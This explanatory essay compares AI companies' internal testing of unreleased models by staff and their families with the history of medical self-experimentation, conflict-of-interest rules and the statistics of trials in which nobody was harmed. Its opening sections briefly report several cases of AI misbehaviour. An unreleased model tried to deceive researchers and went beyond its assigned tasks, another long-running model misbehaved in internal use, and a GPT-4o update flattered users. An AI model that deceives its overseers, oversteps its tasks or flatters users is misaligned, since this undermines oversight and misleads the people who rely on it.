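# When AI developers test unreleased systems on themselves and their families

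## How an AI system reaches its builders before the public

In 2026, some employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were using an unreleased AI model that could work alone for hours or days. The model misbehaved in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused the employees' access, used the failures to develop new tests and closer monitoring, and then allowed limited use again, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

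People who build AI systems are usually the first to use them. Employees may use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can, and some let their partners and children try it at home. Long before computers, doctors did much the same with vaccines and drugs. The practice can catch faults early, but it also means that people with money, careers and affection invested in a system decide whether it is safe, partly based on their own experience with it.

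### From the end of training to release

A chatbot starts as a model that has learned to predict text from an enormous amount of writing. Its developers then train it further on good sample answers and reward it for responses that score well on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the resulting release candidates at that time. Staff ran each candidate through sets of questions on mathematics, coding and conversation, and checked it for dangerous behaviour. Experienced model designers also talked with it at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". If the results looked good, the company gave the model to a small number of customers and studied their ratings and how they used it before launching it for everyone.

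By late 2026 the process had more checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 summarized it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, the model runs in a sealed environment with no internet. Before internal deployment, it has to pass tests of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily people can monitor it. Employees then use it for real work, for instance through a staff version of ChatGPT, and what they find informs the decision to release it. OpenAI treats the move to internal deployment as a large increase in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

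Staff may have a model to themselves for weeks. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Outside evaluators may get access late in this period. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether outside safety tests had finished before broad staff use began. One said that only some had, those on cyber-offence, on scheming and on whether a model understands its own situation. Another said that outside testing finished after broad staff use had begun. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented outside access of any model of its period, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and the evaluator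 METR got it four weeks before release.

Friends and family get access next, if at all. OpenAI's three stages don't include a separate one for them, though about 50 tried a ChatGPT prototype in 2022, according to a Verge story that techyes (2024) reposted. This kind of access is informal, such as a link sent to a sister or a prototype brought home.

After that, the system goes to a limited set of customers, usually picked by the company, but governments have begun to take an interest in this stage. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration, citing security, asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer.

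For general releases, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommend safeguards. Top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI dropped the model, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, after the model tried to deceive researchers during internal testing and went beyond its assigned tasks.

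### Work, trial, home and self-experiment

The phrase "using it internally" can refer to different activities. An engineer with early access to a model might have it fix a bug, which is internal use for work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern the practice, calls this "internal deployment". The engineer might also join colleagues who try to provoke false or offensive answers and report what they find. This is a staff trial, meaning internal use whose purpose is to find out how the system behaves. The industry word is "dogfooding", from the idea of eating one's own dog food. Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai thanked 80,000 employees for a "company-wide dogfood" of the chatbot Bard, in a memo that CNBC published and Newsio (2023) reposted.

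Suppose a developer takes a prototype home and her son plays with it. This is a household test, the use of an unreleased system in the home of someone who works on it, where relatives, children or guests come into contact with it. If she draws up a plan to talk to a companion chatbot every night for a month and record what happens to her mood, that would be self-experimentation, which is research where the investigator is also a subject.

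The differences affect what people learn. A self-experiment at least starts with a question, while ordinary work with a model produces evidence only if somebody keeps a record. This is presumably why the Future of Life Institute, in a later survey, asked companies whether they log all inputs and outputs during internal use and store them for at least 30 days.

They also affect who agreed to what. The engineer chose her job, but her son didn't. Most people in a staff trial are poor examples of self-experimenters, since somebody else designed the trial and asked them to join. Business Insider reported that in February 2023 Pichai asked every Google employee to spend two to four hours that week testing Bard. Many were probably glad to, but a request from the head of the company carries some pressure. Research ethics uses the term "undue influence" for pressure from a boss, colleague or parent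 that makes a yes less than free.

### Designer, subject, observer, judge

In a large drug trial, a company designs the drug, volunteers take it, doctors record what happens (often without knowing who got the real pill), and a regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. At an AI company, one person can help train the model, use it, decide which of its oddities are worth reporting, and have a say in whether it ships. Some of these roles overlapped at OpenAI in 2022, when co-founder John Schulman made the final call to release ChatGPT, according to the account that techyes reposted.

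Having designers test their own model has some benefits. A designer knows where the model is likely to fail, and may recognise a fault that an outsider would put down to bad luck. But she also knows how to phrase requests that the model can handle, and may do so without thinking. If she is also the only person recording how the model affects her, nobody records the effects she doesn't notice. And an observer who also judges how serious the faults are can come to see a fault as minor as the launch date approaches.

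In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing to launch an update to its model GPT-4o when some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the test scores were good and the small group of customers who had tried it liked it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The testers had noticed that something was wrong, though they had not identified the problem as flattery. The company's mistake was to give a vague warning from its own staff less weight than encouraging numbers. It has since promised to let such warnings block a launch.

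### Where the conflict of interest lies

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medicine. The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines it as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement or action on a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional's role exists to serve, such as patients' welfare or honest research. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favours to friends and family. Most are legitimate, and they become a problem only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

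For someone judging whether an AI system is safe to release, the primary interest is the safety of the people it will affect. Secondary interests include money, since employees may hold equity that can rise in value with a successful launch. A launch can also make a career, and a person who delays one may lose out at the next promotion. Deadline pressure is greatest when a rival has launched first. Prakash (2023) reports in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* that ChatGPT forced Google to bring its own chatbot to market quickly. Pride is another secondary interest, and Pichai's memo openly encouraged it. Early access can also be a favour to family.

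Rules on conflicts of interest mostly deal with money. The National Academies say this is because money is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, and they do not regard it as more corrupting. Such rules can miss a developer's attachment to its own work. A company could in principle keep shareholders out of its release decisions and still leave those decisions to people who had spent two years on the model.

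The Academies hold that a conflict of interest exists whether or not it has influenced anyone. People accused of one often reply that they would never let it sway them, or ask others to look at the decision itself. The Academies answer that people can be influenced without knowing it, and that outsiders can seldom check the decision before the damage occurs. Checking is even harder with an unreleased model, because outsiders often cannot try it.

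A builder can also reply, "I gave it to my own children." This is good evidence that she believes the system is safe, and it makes cynical fraud unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that she is right, because an unconscious bias would also produce a sincere belief. Taking the system home may create a second problem, which the Academies call a conflict of obligation. She owes her children protection and she owes the public an honest test. Neither duty is secondary, and they may require different things of her.

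### What "nobody was harmed" shows

Suppose that a system harms a fraction *p* of the people who use it, and that each person's outcome is independent of the others'. The chance that *n* testers all come through unharmed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that still fits reasonably well with a clean result, set that chance at 5% and solve:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one harm in a trial of that size would have been more than 95%.

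| Testers, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate of harm | The same rate among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the builder) | 95% | 950 million people |
| 4 (a household) | 53% | 530 million |
| 50 (the friends and family who tried ChatGPT) | 5.8% | 58 million |
| 80,000 (the Google staff who tried Bard) | about 1 in 27,000 | 37,000 |

Each row shows the rates of harm that a trial of that size would rule out if no one were harmed. It does not mean that no one was harmed in that trial. For more than about 30 people, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. By this rule, a company would need about three million testers to lower the bound to one in a million.

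The true rate may be below the upper bound, or even zero, and the difference can matter a great deal. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical screening, analyzes a test with no false positives in 13,000 cases. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct, but if it is at the upper bound, only 1.7% of positive results are correct.

A fair objection to using the formula by itself is that it ignores what people already know. One builder's week without harm can't rule out that a new chatbot would harm 95% of its users, but nobody who has watched earlier chatbots believes that it might. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they already know, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in later calculations. That seems right for familiar harms, but experience with older models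 may be a poor guide to a system that can do something new.

The calculation also holds only if testers resemble the eventual users. Staff are working adults, most of them know roughly how the system works, and they expect it to make mistakes. The public includes teenagers, people in a mental-health crisis and people who intend harm. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI conceded that customers had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had not been a primary focus for the company. Prakash reported that Pichai had 80,000 employee testers but still warned that the public would "surprise us". For a harm that befalls only children, *n* is the number of children who took part, so a test on 80,000 adults and no children leaves the bound at 100%.

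The other assumption is that someone would notice the harm and report it. If testers report only one harm in ten, the bound rises tenfold, and the 80,000 clean reports are compatible with about 370,000 injured people among a billion users. There are good reasons to expect staff to under-report. Someone who uses a chatbot for two to four hours cannot discover how six months of relying on it would affect them. Flattery is pleasant, so the people it affects may well give it a thumbs-up. An employee may also hesitate to file a report that delays colleagues' work.

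Some harms from an unreleased model never reach the person testing it. An engineer can use a model without any trouble while a thief copies it from the company's servers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a powerful model still in internal use can endanger outsiders through theft, misuse by an employee or its own unwanted actions. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now touch on such risks.

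## What the record of medical self-experimentation shows

Doctors have tried drugs, vaccines and germs on themselves for more than two centuries, while AI companies began trying chatbots on their own staff only a few years ago. Enough of those doctors wrote down what happened for later researchers to count the cases.

### Weisse's count of 465 cases

Allen Weisse, a New Jersey cardiologist, surveyed medical self-experimentation in the *Texas Heart Institute Journal* in 2012 to find out how common it was, who did it, how dangerous it had been and whether it was dying out. The blogger o957 (2025) quotes parts of the method and results in notes that share the paper's title, *Self-Experimentation And Its Role In Medical Research*. Weisse started with 514 episodes, discarded the 49 from before 1800, and sorted the other 465 into 50-year periods and six fields: infectious disease (including vaccines),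 anaesthesia, physiology, pharmacology, radiology and oncology. The United States accounted for 33% of the cases, Germany for 15%, the United Kingdom for 13%, Russia for 11% and France for 8%.

Infectious disease was the largest field of medical self-experimentation in the nineteenth century. Self-experiments peaked in the first half of the twentieth century and became much rarer after 1950. They also came in bursts. Many doctors tried general anaesthesia on themselves after it arrived in the mid-1800s, and local anaesthesia after it arrived in the 1880s, then stopped as anaesthesia became routine, according to the medical magazine Proto (2017). The magazine links the decline after 1950 partly to the research rules that followed the Second World War.

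Two of Weisse's results are repeated most often. Eight people died as a direct result of their experiments (Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2025, *Self-censorship*), which is 1.7% of the 465. Discover Magazine's *These five doctors experimented on themselves and made big breakthroughs* reports that 89% of the experiments supported the experimenter's hypothesis. Neither figure is enough to show that self-experimentation is fairly safe or usually right.

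### Missing deaths and missing failures

A second count makes the death rate look doubtful. *The relevance to medical science of doctors' self-challenge experiments with pathogens* (Brabin and Brabin, 2024) covers only medical staff who deliberately exposed themselves to infectious material between 1767 and 2022. It reports about 180 experiments and mentions 11 deaths, six before 1874 and five after, a death rate of about 6%. So it lists more deaths in one of Weisse's six fields than he found in all of them. Its slightly longer period explains little of the difference, since nearly all the deaths it lists came after 1800.

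Part of the gap may come from differences in what counts as a death from a self-experiment. Brabin and Brabin's tables include a Paris medical student who killed himself after infecting himself with syphilis, and the German researcher Fritz Schaudinn, whose fatal amoeba infection was only "probably" deliberate. They don't count James Carroll, a doctor who recovered from yellow fever in 1900 and died seven years later of heart damage that the fever may have caused.

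The larger problem is that nobody kept a register. Brabin and Brabin warn that their tables may be missing deaths and that many self-experiments probably went unreported. One of their main sources was a reference book by Arsen Fiks. While planning such a book, Fiks used *Self-Experimenters Sought* to ask readers of the magazine *The Scientist* to write in about their own self-experiments and those of their colleagues. Including colleagues helps, but such an appeal is still more likely to miss people who have died or would rather forget their experiments than people who are alive and proud of their results.

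Uneventful self-tests also go unrecorded, and if thousands of them are missing, the recorded death rate is too high. Around 1912, three German researchers, Fritz Bleichröder, Ernst Unger and W. Loeb, pushed catheters (thin flexible tubes) into blood vessels. According to *Right Heart Catheterization*, a medical review, they also did this to themselves but hardly documented it. A later account of their work records only that they probed the veins of four people and that no one was harmed.

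A count of deaths also leaves out people who were seriously harmed but survived. Proto describes how Philip Kennedy, an Atlanta neurologist, had electrodes implanted in his own healthy brain in Belize in 2014, after US regulators had withdrawn permission to use his implants in patients. His brain swelled, and he woke up unable to speak or move. He eventually recovered, so his case would look harmless in a count of deaths. Slow harms are even easier to miss. Walter Dodd, an early X-ray specialist in Boston, suffered severe skin damage and pain from his work before he died in 1916, and nobody could have predicted this from his first exposures.

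The success rate has a similar problem, and some simple arithmetic shows how large it could be. Suppose that a share *s* of all self-experiments succeed, and that a success is *k* times as likely as a failure to get written up. The share of successes in the written record is then

*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If half of all self-experiments succeed and successes are eight times as likely as failures to be published, 89% of published self-experiments will be successes, which matches Weisse's figure. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it seems likely to be well above 1, because a doctor who felt fine after a self-experiment and learned nothing from it had little reason to publish.

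Proto describes success in self-experimentation as valuable data or results that supported the hypothesis. This definition has a serious weakness in a field where people test their own ideas on their own bodies, because a result can support a hypothesis that is false.

### Forssmann's catheter

In 1929, German doctors still believed that no instrument should enter the living human heart. Werner Forssmann, a surgeon in his twenties, had seen a picture of a horse with a tube running through a vein into its heart and believed the same could be done in people. He hoped the method would let doctors deliver drugs straight to the heart. His boss forbade the procedure, according to the Nobel Prize's *Werner Forssmann*.

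Werner Forssmann practised on corpses before experimenting on himself. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Werner Forssmann*, he then put a catheter into a vein in his arm, pushed it in 65 centimetres and walked to the X-ray room, where he used the images to guide it into the right side of his heart. A horrified colleague tried to pull it out and failed. Forssmann was unharmed and came away with an X-ray picture.

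Forssmann needed only one subject, himself, to show that a tube can reach a human heart without killing the person. The X-ray mattered as much as his survival because it confirmed where the tube was. Forssmann pointed out in his Nobel lecture, *The Role of Heart Catheterization and Angiocardiography* (1956), that Bleichröder, Unger and Loeb had worked without X-ray checks, so they could only presume where their catheters had gone.

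Forssmann's experiment gave almost no evidence about how often the procedure would kill. By the calculation used earlier for AI testers, a single unharmed subject rules out only a death rate above 95%. Forssmann was also young and healthy, while the people who might need the procedure had diseased hearts.

Forssmann also did not show that the catheter was useful. He made no measurements of clinical value, according to *Milestones in Understanding Pulmonary Circulation*, a history of the field. Otto Klein in Prague reported the first ones, from a series of patients, about six months after Forssmann's paper. Klein used Fick's principle to calculate how much blood each heart pumped per minute. He divided the oxygen that the patient's body took up per minute by the difference in oxygen content between the blood leaving the heart for the body and the blood returning from it. Doctors could draw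 the outgoing blood from an artery, but the returning blood had to come from the heart itself, which they could reach with the catheter. In 1941 André Cournand and Hilmert Ranges presented the catheter as a method for examining patients. Forssmann shared the 1956 Nobel Prize with Cournand and another American-based researcher, Dickinson Richards.

Forssmann blamed the delay on missing equipment and colleagues' ethical objections. His career suffered in the meantime. According to the medical honour society Alpha Omega Alpha (2021), an influential surgeon told him he might lecture in a circus but not in a respectable German university. He went on to inject X-ray dyes through catheters into himself and into dogs, which his mother looked after at home because hospitals had no room for them.

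### Marshall's drink

Barry Marshall and the pathologist Robin Warren found spiral bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in diseased stomachs. In 1982 they finished a study of 100 patients. Sixty-five had gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and the bacteria turned up in every patient with a duodenal ulcer and in 80% of those with a gastric ulcer, according to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*. Marshall had plenty of patients, but these results did not show whether the bacteria caused the disease or simply thrived in stomachs that were already damaged.

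The classic way to rule that out is to meet Koch's postulates, a set of conditions for showing that a germ causes a disease. One is that the germ must produce the disease in a healthy host. Marshall tried and failed to infect animals. In 1984 he infected himself without consulting an ethics committee or telling his wife, as the doctor Allan Gaw recounts in an article for MDDUS, which advises doctors on legal matters.

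According to his lecture slides (Marshall, 2018), Marshall grew the bacteria from a patient with gastritis and treated that patient successfully, so he had reason to think that he could be cured too. He had a doctor inspect his stomach through an endoscope, then drank about a billion bacteria. He felt vaguely ill and had bad breath from the third day, and vomited between the fifth and the eighth. On the eighth day, a second endoscopy and a tissue sample showed gastritis.

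Barry Marshall's experiment, in which he drank Helicobacter pylori to test whether it causes gastritis, is about as good as an experiment on one person gets. An endoscopy beforehand showed that he didn't already have gastritis. A tissue sample afterwards showed that he had developed it, so nobody had to rely on how he said he felt. Arthur Morris, a doctor in New Zealand, repeated the experiment in 1987 and stayed infected for three years.

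Marshall's drink showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but he did not get an ulcer. The evidence linking the bacterium to ulcers came from patients. Proto nonetheless credits the drink with proving that the bacterium caused ulcers, and *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (Unwin, Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes it in much the same way. Accounts also differ on the dose, which Brabin and Brabin give as one million bacteria, a thousandth of the figure on Marshall's slides.

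Marshall tested only himself and checked the result after eight days, so he could not realistically have detected the worst effect of *H. pylori*, stomach cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the bacterium as a cause of cancer in humans in 1994. About 1% to 3% of infected people develop stomach cancer, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, a 2026 review. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher would need to follow roughly 100 to 300 infected people for most of their lives.

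### Pettenkofer's cholera

In 1892, Max von Pettenkofer, a leading German authority on public health, drank cholera bacteria at the age of 73. He thought the bacterium could not cause serious disease by itself, while his opponent, Robert Koch, held that it caused cholera and that quarantine could help stop the disease. Pettenkofer asked one of Koch's colleagues for a culture and refused his students' offers to drink it for him. He developed a mild infection and continued to believe his theory.

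Koch's theory could also explain Pettenkofer's mild outcome, because many people swallow cholera bacteria without becoming seriously ill. Suppose that, on Koch's theory, half of those who drank such a culture would escape severe disease. Pettenkofer's theory predicted a mild outcome with certainty, so his result was only twice as likely if he was right as if Koch was. That evidence was far too weak to overturn what doctors had learned from epidemics.

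They would have learned far more from a severe case, and one occurred that same year. Rudolf Emmerich, another German doctor, drank a cholera culture and became sicker than the patient the culture had come from, Brabin and Brabin report. In France, Elie Metchnikoff swallowed the bacteria after neutralising his stomach acid and had no symptoms. If only one of the three men had done the experiment, the conclusion would have depended on which one.

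Pettenkofer was partly right. A person's condition does affect how ill they get, and Brabin and Brabin mention a modern reappraisal that partly vindicates his approach. His mistake was to generalize from his own good luck to everyone else. In 1900, Germany passed an epidemic law based on contagion.

Decades before him, the French doctor Nicolas Chervin, who also opposed quarantine, drank large amounts of a yellow fever patient's black vomit and stayed well. His report led the French Academy to have quarantine laws stopped in 1828, and also influenced policy on cholera and plague. An American doctor, Stubbins Firth, had slept beside yellow fever patients, put their vomit in his eyes and injected their blood, and he stayed well too. None of the early yellow fever self-experimenters whose outcome is known fell ill. They had good evidence that the vomit was harmless to them, but they mistook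 it for evidence about contagion in general without having tested mosquitoes, which spread the disease.

### The yellow fever commission

The US Army sent Major Walter Reed to Cuba in 1900 to find out how yellow fever spread. The theory that mosquitoes carried it was about 20 years old, and most doctors thought it absurd. Reed and his team agreed to experiment on themselves before asking for volunteers. They let mosquitoes feed on yellow fever patients and then on members of the team.

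Reed was in Washington at the time. James Carroll became severely ill, and Jesse Lazear died at 34. A third member, Aristides Agramonte, was also bitten but stayed well. It is not entirely clear how deliberate Lazear's infection was. Proto writes that he "supposedly" let mosquitoes bite him, while Brabin and Brabin write that he allowed one to finish feeding.

The two illnesses were strong evidence that a mosquito bite could transmit the disease, but not proof, since both men worked among patients in a place where yellow fever was common and could have caught it some other way. Comparison cases made other routes less likely. Robert Cook, another doctor in Cuba, slept in the beds of people who had died of yellow fever and ate from their plates without becoming infected. The research continued, and in 1901 a nurse, Clara Maass, died after volunteering to be bitten twice, two months apart. The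 public outcry over her death ended yellow fever experiments on people.

Unlike the cholera drinkers, the commission learned a lot about danger from a handful of subjects, because the harm was quick, severe and common. Self-tests are good at catching harms of that kind, but the commission's subjects risked death.

Reed said that the best justification for experimenting on others was to take the same risk oneself. He encouraged his colleagues to do so but never did it himself. Brabin and Brabin suggest that the Surgeon General may have advised or ordered him not to, which would be a reasonable excuse. Still, his case is a reason to ask exactly who went first, because a whole team can share the credit for courage when only its junior members took the risk.

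### Halassy's tumour

Beata Halassy, a virologist at the University of Zagreb, had a more personal reason than any of these men to experiment on herself, because she had breast cancer. She had a mastectomy and chemotherapy in 2016, and surgeons removed a recurrence in 2018. In 2020 she had a new tumour, two centimetres across, that had grown into her skin and chest muscle. Her earlier cancer had been triple-negative, meaning it lacked the three receptors that most targeted breast cancer drugs act on. Instead of starting with the usual treatment, she decided to inject the tumour with viruses she had grown in her own laboratory.

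Researchers were already studying cancer-killing viruses, mostly in patients with advanced disease whose immune systems had been through many rounds of treatment. Halassy wanted to see whether viruses could shrink a tumour before surgery. Her oncologists agreed to monitor her and to step in if she got worse. Forčić, Mršić and colleagues (2024), in *An Unconventional Case Study of Neoadjuvant Oncolytic Virotherapy for Recurrent Breast Cancer*, a report that Halassy co-wrote, set out what happened:

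- Over three weeks she had seven injections of a measles strain used in childhood vaccines. Three injections of vesicular stomatitis virus, an animal virus that causes flu-like symptoms in people at worst, came next. She switched viruses in case her immune system learned to block the first.
- The tumour measured 2.47 cubic centimetres at the start and swelled to 4.28 by the eighth day. When surgeons removed it after two months, it measured 0.91.
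- It had come away from the skin and muscle, and immune cells had moved into it in large numbers. The only serious discomfort was a fever after the first injection of the second virus.
- She was free of cancer 45 months after the operation. Her two earlier recurrences had come after 22 and 21 months.

The shrinkage is the most convincing part. It happened before the surgery and before any other new treatment, and doctors tracked it with repeated scans. A tumour that invades muscle seldom loses 63% of its volume in two months on its own. However, the first volume came from scans and the last from measuring the tumour after its removal, and the two methods may not agree exactly.

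Halassy's 45-month remission is much harder to interpret. A biopsy taken before the first injection showed that the tumour had changed type and now carried large amounts of HER2, a protein that the drug trastuzumab targets. Halassy took trastuzumab for a year after the operation. Her remission could be due to the viruses, the surgery, the drug or some combination, and with one patient there is no way to separate their effects. She had also not purified the viruses, and according to the report, leftover material from the cells she grew them in could have affected the result.

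Forčić and colleagues advise other patients against treating themselves with viruses as a first approach, and ask for formal trials. Halassy had trouble getting the report published because some journals objected to the ethics of self-experimentation. *The 16th international oncolytic virotherapy conference*, a meeting report, summarizes her talk and presents the 45 months as a sign of the treatment's promise, but omits the trastuzumab.

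### Possible is easier to show than safe

One case can prove that something is possible, as Forssmann did with his own heart and Marshall with his own stomach, but showing that something is safe takes many more people. Unwin and colleagues, who want medicine to do more very small studies, cite both men as examples of how closely observing a few people can show how something works. They still regard large trials as indispensable for finding rare harms.

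Self-tests can also reveal effects that nobody was looking for. In the 1940s, drug researchers at the Danish company Medicinalco routinely took the firm's new drugs and called themselves the "Death Battalion". The company encouraged this with a glass of port for each blood sample. Hurley writes in *Hektoen International* that the medical research director, Erik Jacobsen, felt ill after his lunchtime beer while he was trying the drug disulfiram, and that a colleague had noticed something similar. Nobody had planned to test the drug with beer. The researchers found the effect because they went about their ordinary lives while taking it, and disulfiram became a treatment for alcohol dependence.

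Some self-experimenters tried to learn more from a single subject. In 1897 Waldemar Haffkine took three times the normal dose of his own plague vaccine in front of the students and principal of a Bombay medical college. He had a high fever and a headache, and recovered. A triple dose makes common side effects more likely to appear, but it can't show who is unusually vulnerable. Haffkine's main aim was to win the trust of a sceptical public.

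Many people have seen self-experimentation as a reason to trust researchers. Tom Rivers, a leading twentieth-century American virologist, said that if someone offered him an untried vaccine, he would ask whether they had taken it and tell them to go to hell if they hadn't. Colleagues also expected vaccine makers to inoculate their families. The physician Lawrence Altman, who wrote a history of self-experimentation, told the Daily Herald that a researcher's willingness to go first "should be reassuring" to later patients.

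John Kolmer and Maurice Brodie would have passed Rivers's test. In the mid-1930s they developed rival polio vaccines in the United States, and each took his own. Kolmer had no ill effects and Brodie had only some local inflammation, but both vaccines caused polio in some of the children who received them. The men may already have been immune from earlier exposure to the virus, which small children had had less time to encounter. The Spanish doctor Jaime Ferrán had made a similar mistake in 1885. He survived his own cholera vaccine and gave it to thousands of people, some of whom died because it still contained live bacteria. In Tunisia in 1916, Charles Nicolle brushed infected lice and serum from recovered typhus patients onto his own skin and stayed well, but the children he then tried it on caught typhus.

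## How medicine's institutions responded to self-experimentation

Ferrán, Kolmer and Nicolle each took a risk themselves before exposing other people to it, and many doctors of their time thought that going first helped to justify the risk to others. Researchers saw self-experimentation as an ethical way to do science until the late twentieth century, according to *Going first*, an article on self-experiments with COVID-19 vaccines. The bodies that govern medical research have since mostly dropped that view, but they still disagree about researchers who experiment only on themselves.

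### The exception in the Nuremberg Code

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted a group of Nazi doctors and officials over experiments on prisoners. Their judgment contained ten rules for research on people, which became *The Nuremberg Code*. Article 5 forbids an experiment if there is reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps, in those experiments where the experimental physicians also serve as subjects".

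A doctor who risks only her own life can plausibly call it her own business, but the word "also" seems to extend the clause to experiments in which other people run the same risk. The word "perhaps" suggests that the judges had doubts.

The health lawyer George Annas argues in *Self experimentation and the Nuremberg Code* (2010) that the exception came from the needs of the trial. The prosecutors expected the defendants to answer that American military doctors had also knowingly risked their subjects' lives, especially in Walter Reed's yellow fever work. Leo Alexander, a doctor working for the prosecution, wanted article 5 to mention Reed's experiments by name. His colleague Andrew Ivy proposed an exception for yellow fever experiments in which the experimenters "serve as subjects along with non-scientific personnel".

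The yellow fever work came up when the defence cross-examined Ivy. He said he couldn't recall the details, but argued that the American doctors, unlike the Nazi ones, had not acted under government or military orders. The distinction was a narrow one, because the US Army had sent Reed to Cuba. Nobody testified that a doctor's willingness to be a subject could justify risking someone else's life. Reed would have been an awkward example for that argument, because he never took the risk himself.

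Annas thinks the judges should have left the exception out. If an experiment kills one subject in ten, a volunteer's chance of dying is one in ten whether or not the doctor takes part. The doctor's participation also hardly changes what researchers can learn from the experiment. It shows that the doctor is sincere, but that doesn't settle whether the volunteer should take part.

### What later rules say and leave out

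The main international code for medical research is the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964 and has revised several times. It doesn't mention self-experimentation, and it allows research on people only if the importance of the aim outweighs the risks to them, with no exception for studies in which the researcher takes part. Codes written after Nuremberg abandoned the idea that self-experimentation can justify a higher risk, as Scientific American points out, and relied on independent review and informed consent instead.

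In the United States, a regulation called the Common Rule covers human research that most federal agencies conduct or fund, and requires an ethics board to approve much of it in advance. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a human subject as a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or samples. The definitions don't specify whether investigators can be their own subjects. Some boards have barred investigators from enrolling in their own studies and others decide case by case, according to *Scientists discuss experiments on self*, a Harvard Gazette report on a panel at the university's School of Public Health.

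The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a clinical investigation in its drug regulations as any experiment involving "one or more human subjects", so a trial on one person counts. Endocrine News' *Mad Scientists* reports that the FDA treats self-experimentation like any other human trial, and that investigators need a review board's approval before they can enrol themselves.

For a researcher in the United States, then, the position is roughly this:

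- Someone who tests an unapproved drug or vaccine on herself should expect the FDA's rules to apply, including the need for a board's approval.
- Someone who uses an employer's laboratory, money or name needs whatever approval the employer requires, and employers differ.
- Several investigators who serve as subjects in the same study should seek approval, since each is a subject in research that others are running.
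- Someone who tries an ordinary product on herself, at home and at her own expense, probably needs no approval.

Chris Buck, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), ran into several of these rules at once. He wanted to take home yeast that carried a protein from BK polyomavirus, a common virus implicated in some bladder cancers, brew beer with it, drink it, and prick his finger to test for antibodies. On his blog, cbuck, he writes that an institutional ethics committee rejected the plan. *Why yeast based vaccines could be a big deal for biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the committee also said he couldn't eat the yeast unless the FDA had first registered it as an investigational new drug. Buck argued that yeast is a food. He already had approval to collect his own blood by finger prick for laboratory tests, so the NIH did not ban all self-experiments.

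Buck then recreated the yeast in a home laboratory with his own money, and set up a nonprofit so that he could act as a private citizen. Smithsonian Magazine's *This scientist brewed and drank his own vaccine beer* reports that he drank a pint a day for five days, took two more five-day courses at seven-week intervals, and produced antibodies to two types of the virus. Buck says the committee responded that the kitchen experiment was "related" to his official duties and therefore counted as unauthorized research on a human subject, which can be grounds for dismissal. He also accuses an official of keeping his application from the full committee. Science News' *He made beer that’s also a vaccine. Now controversy is brewing* reports that the NIH would not discuss personnel matters with reporters, so most of what is public about the committee's reasoning comes from Buck.

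### "There is nobody else to protect"

Buck and his brother wrote a legal and ethical defence of his experiment. An unnamed researcher made much the same case to a journal. He had starved himself of a vital nutrient until he showed clear signs of deficiency, and he was appealing against the journal's rejection of his two papers about it. The journal turned down the appeal but took his arguments to COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises scholarly journals. The argument runs as follows:

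1. Ethics review exists to protect subjects from investigators who might mislead or exploit them.
2. Someone who experiments only on himself can't exploit himself or fail to obtain his own consent.
3. A competent adult may take risks that fall on nobody else.
4. An ethics board therefore has no business stopping him.

Both men were defending experiments they had already done, and Buck's job was in danger. These are good reasons to test each premise, though they don't make the argument wrong.

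The first premise leaves out part of what ethics boards do. Pugh and other Oxford-based ethicists point out that research ethics limits the risks people may accept even with full consent, partly to maintain public trust in science. An honest self-experimenter can also misjudge a risk. Annas discusses three Danish doctors who tested on themselves whether the body can absorb alcohol through the feet. He thinks they were right that the experiment was safe, but he would still let an institution ask a committee to confirm this. The doctors conceded that a small change to the plan, such as "eyeball drinking", could make it much more dangerous.

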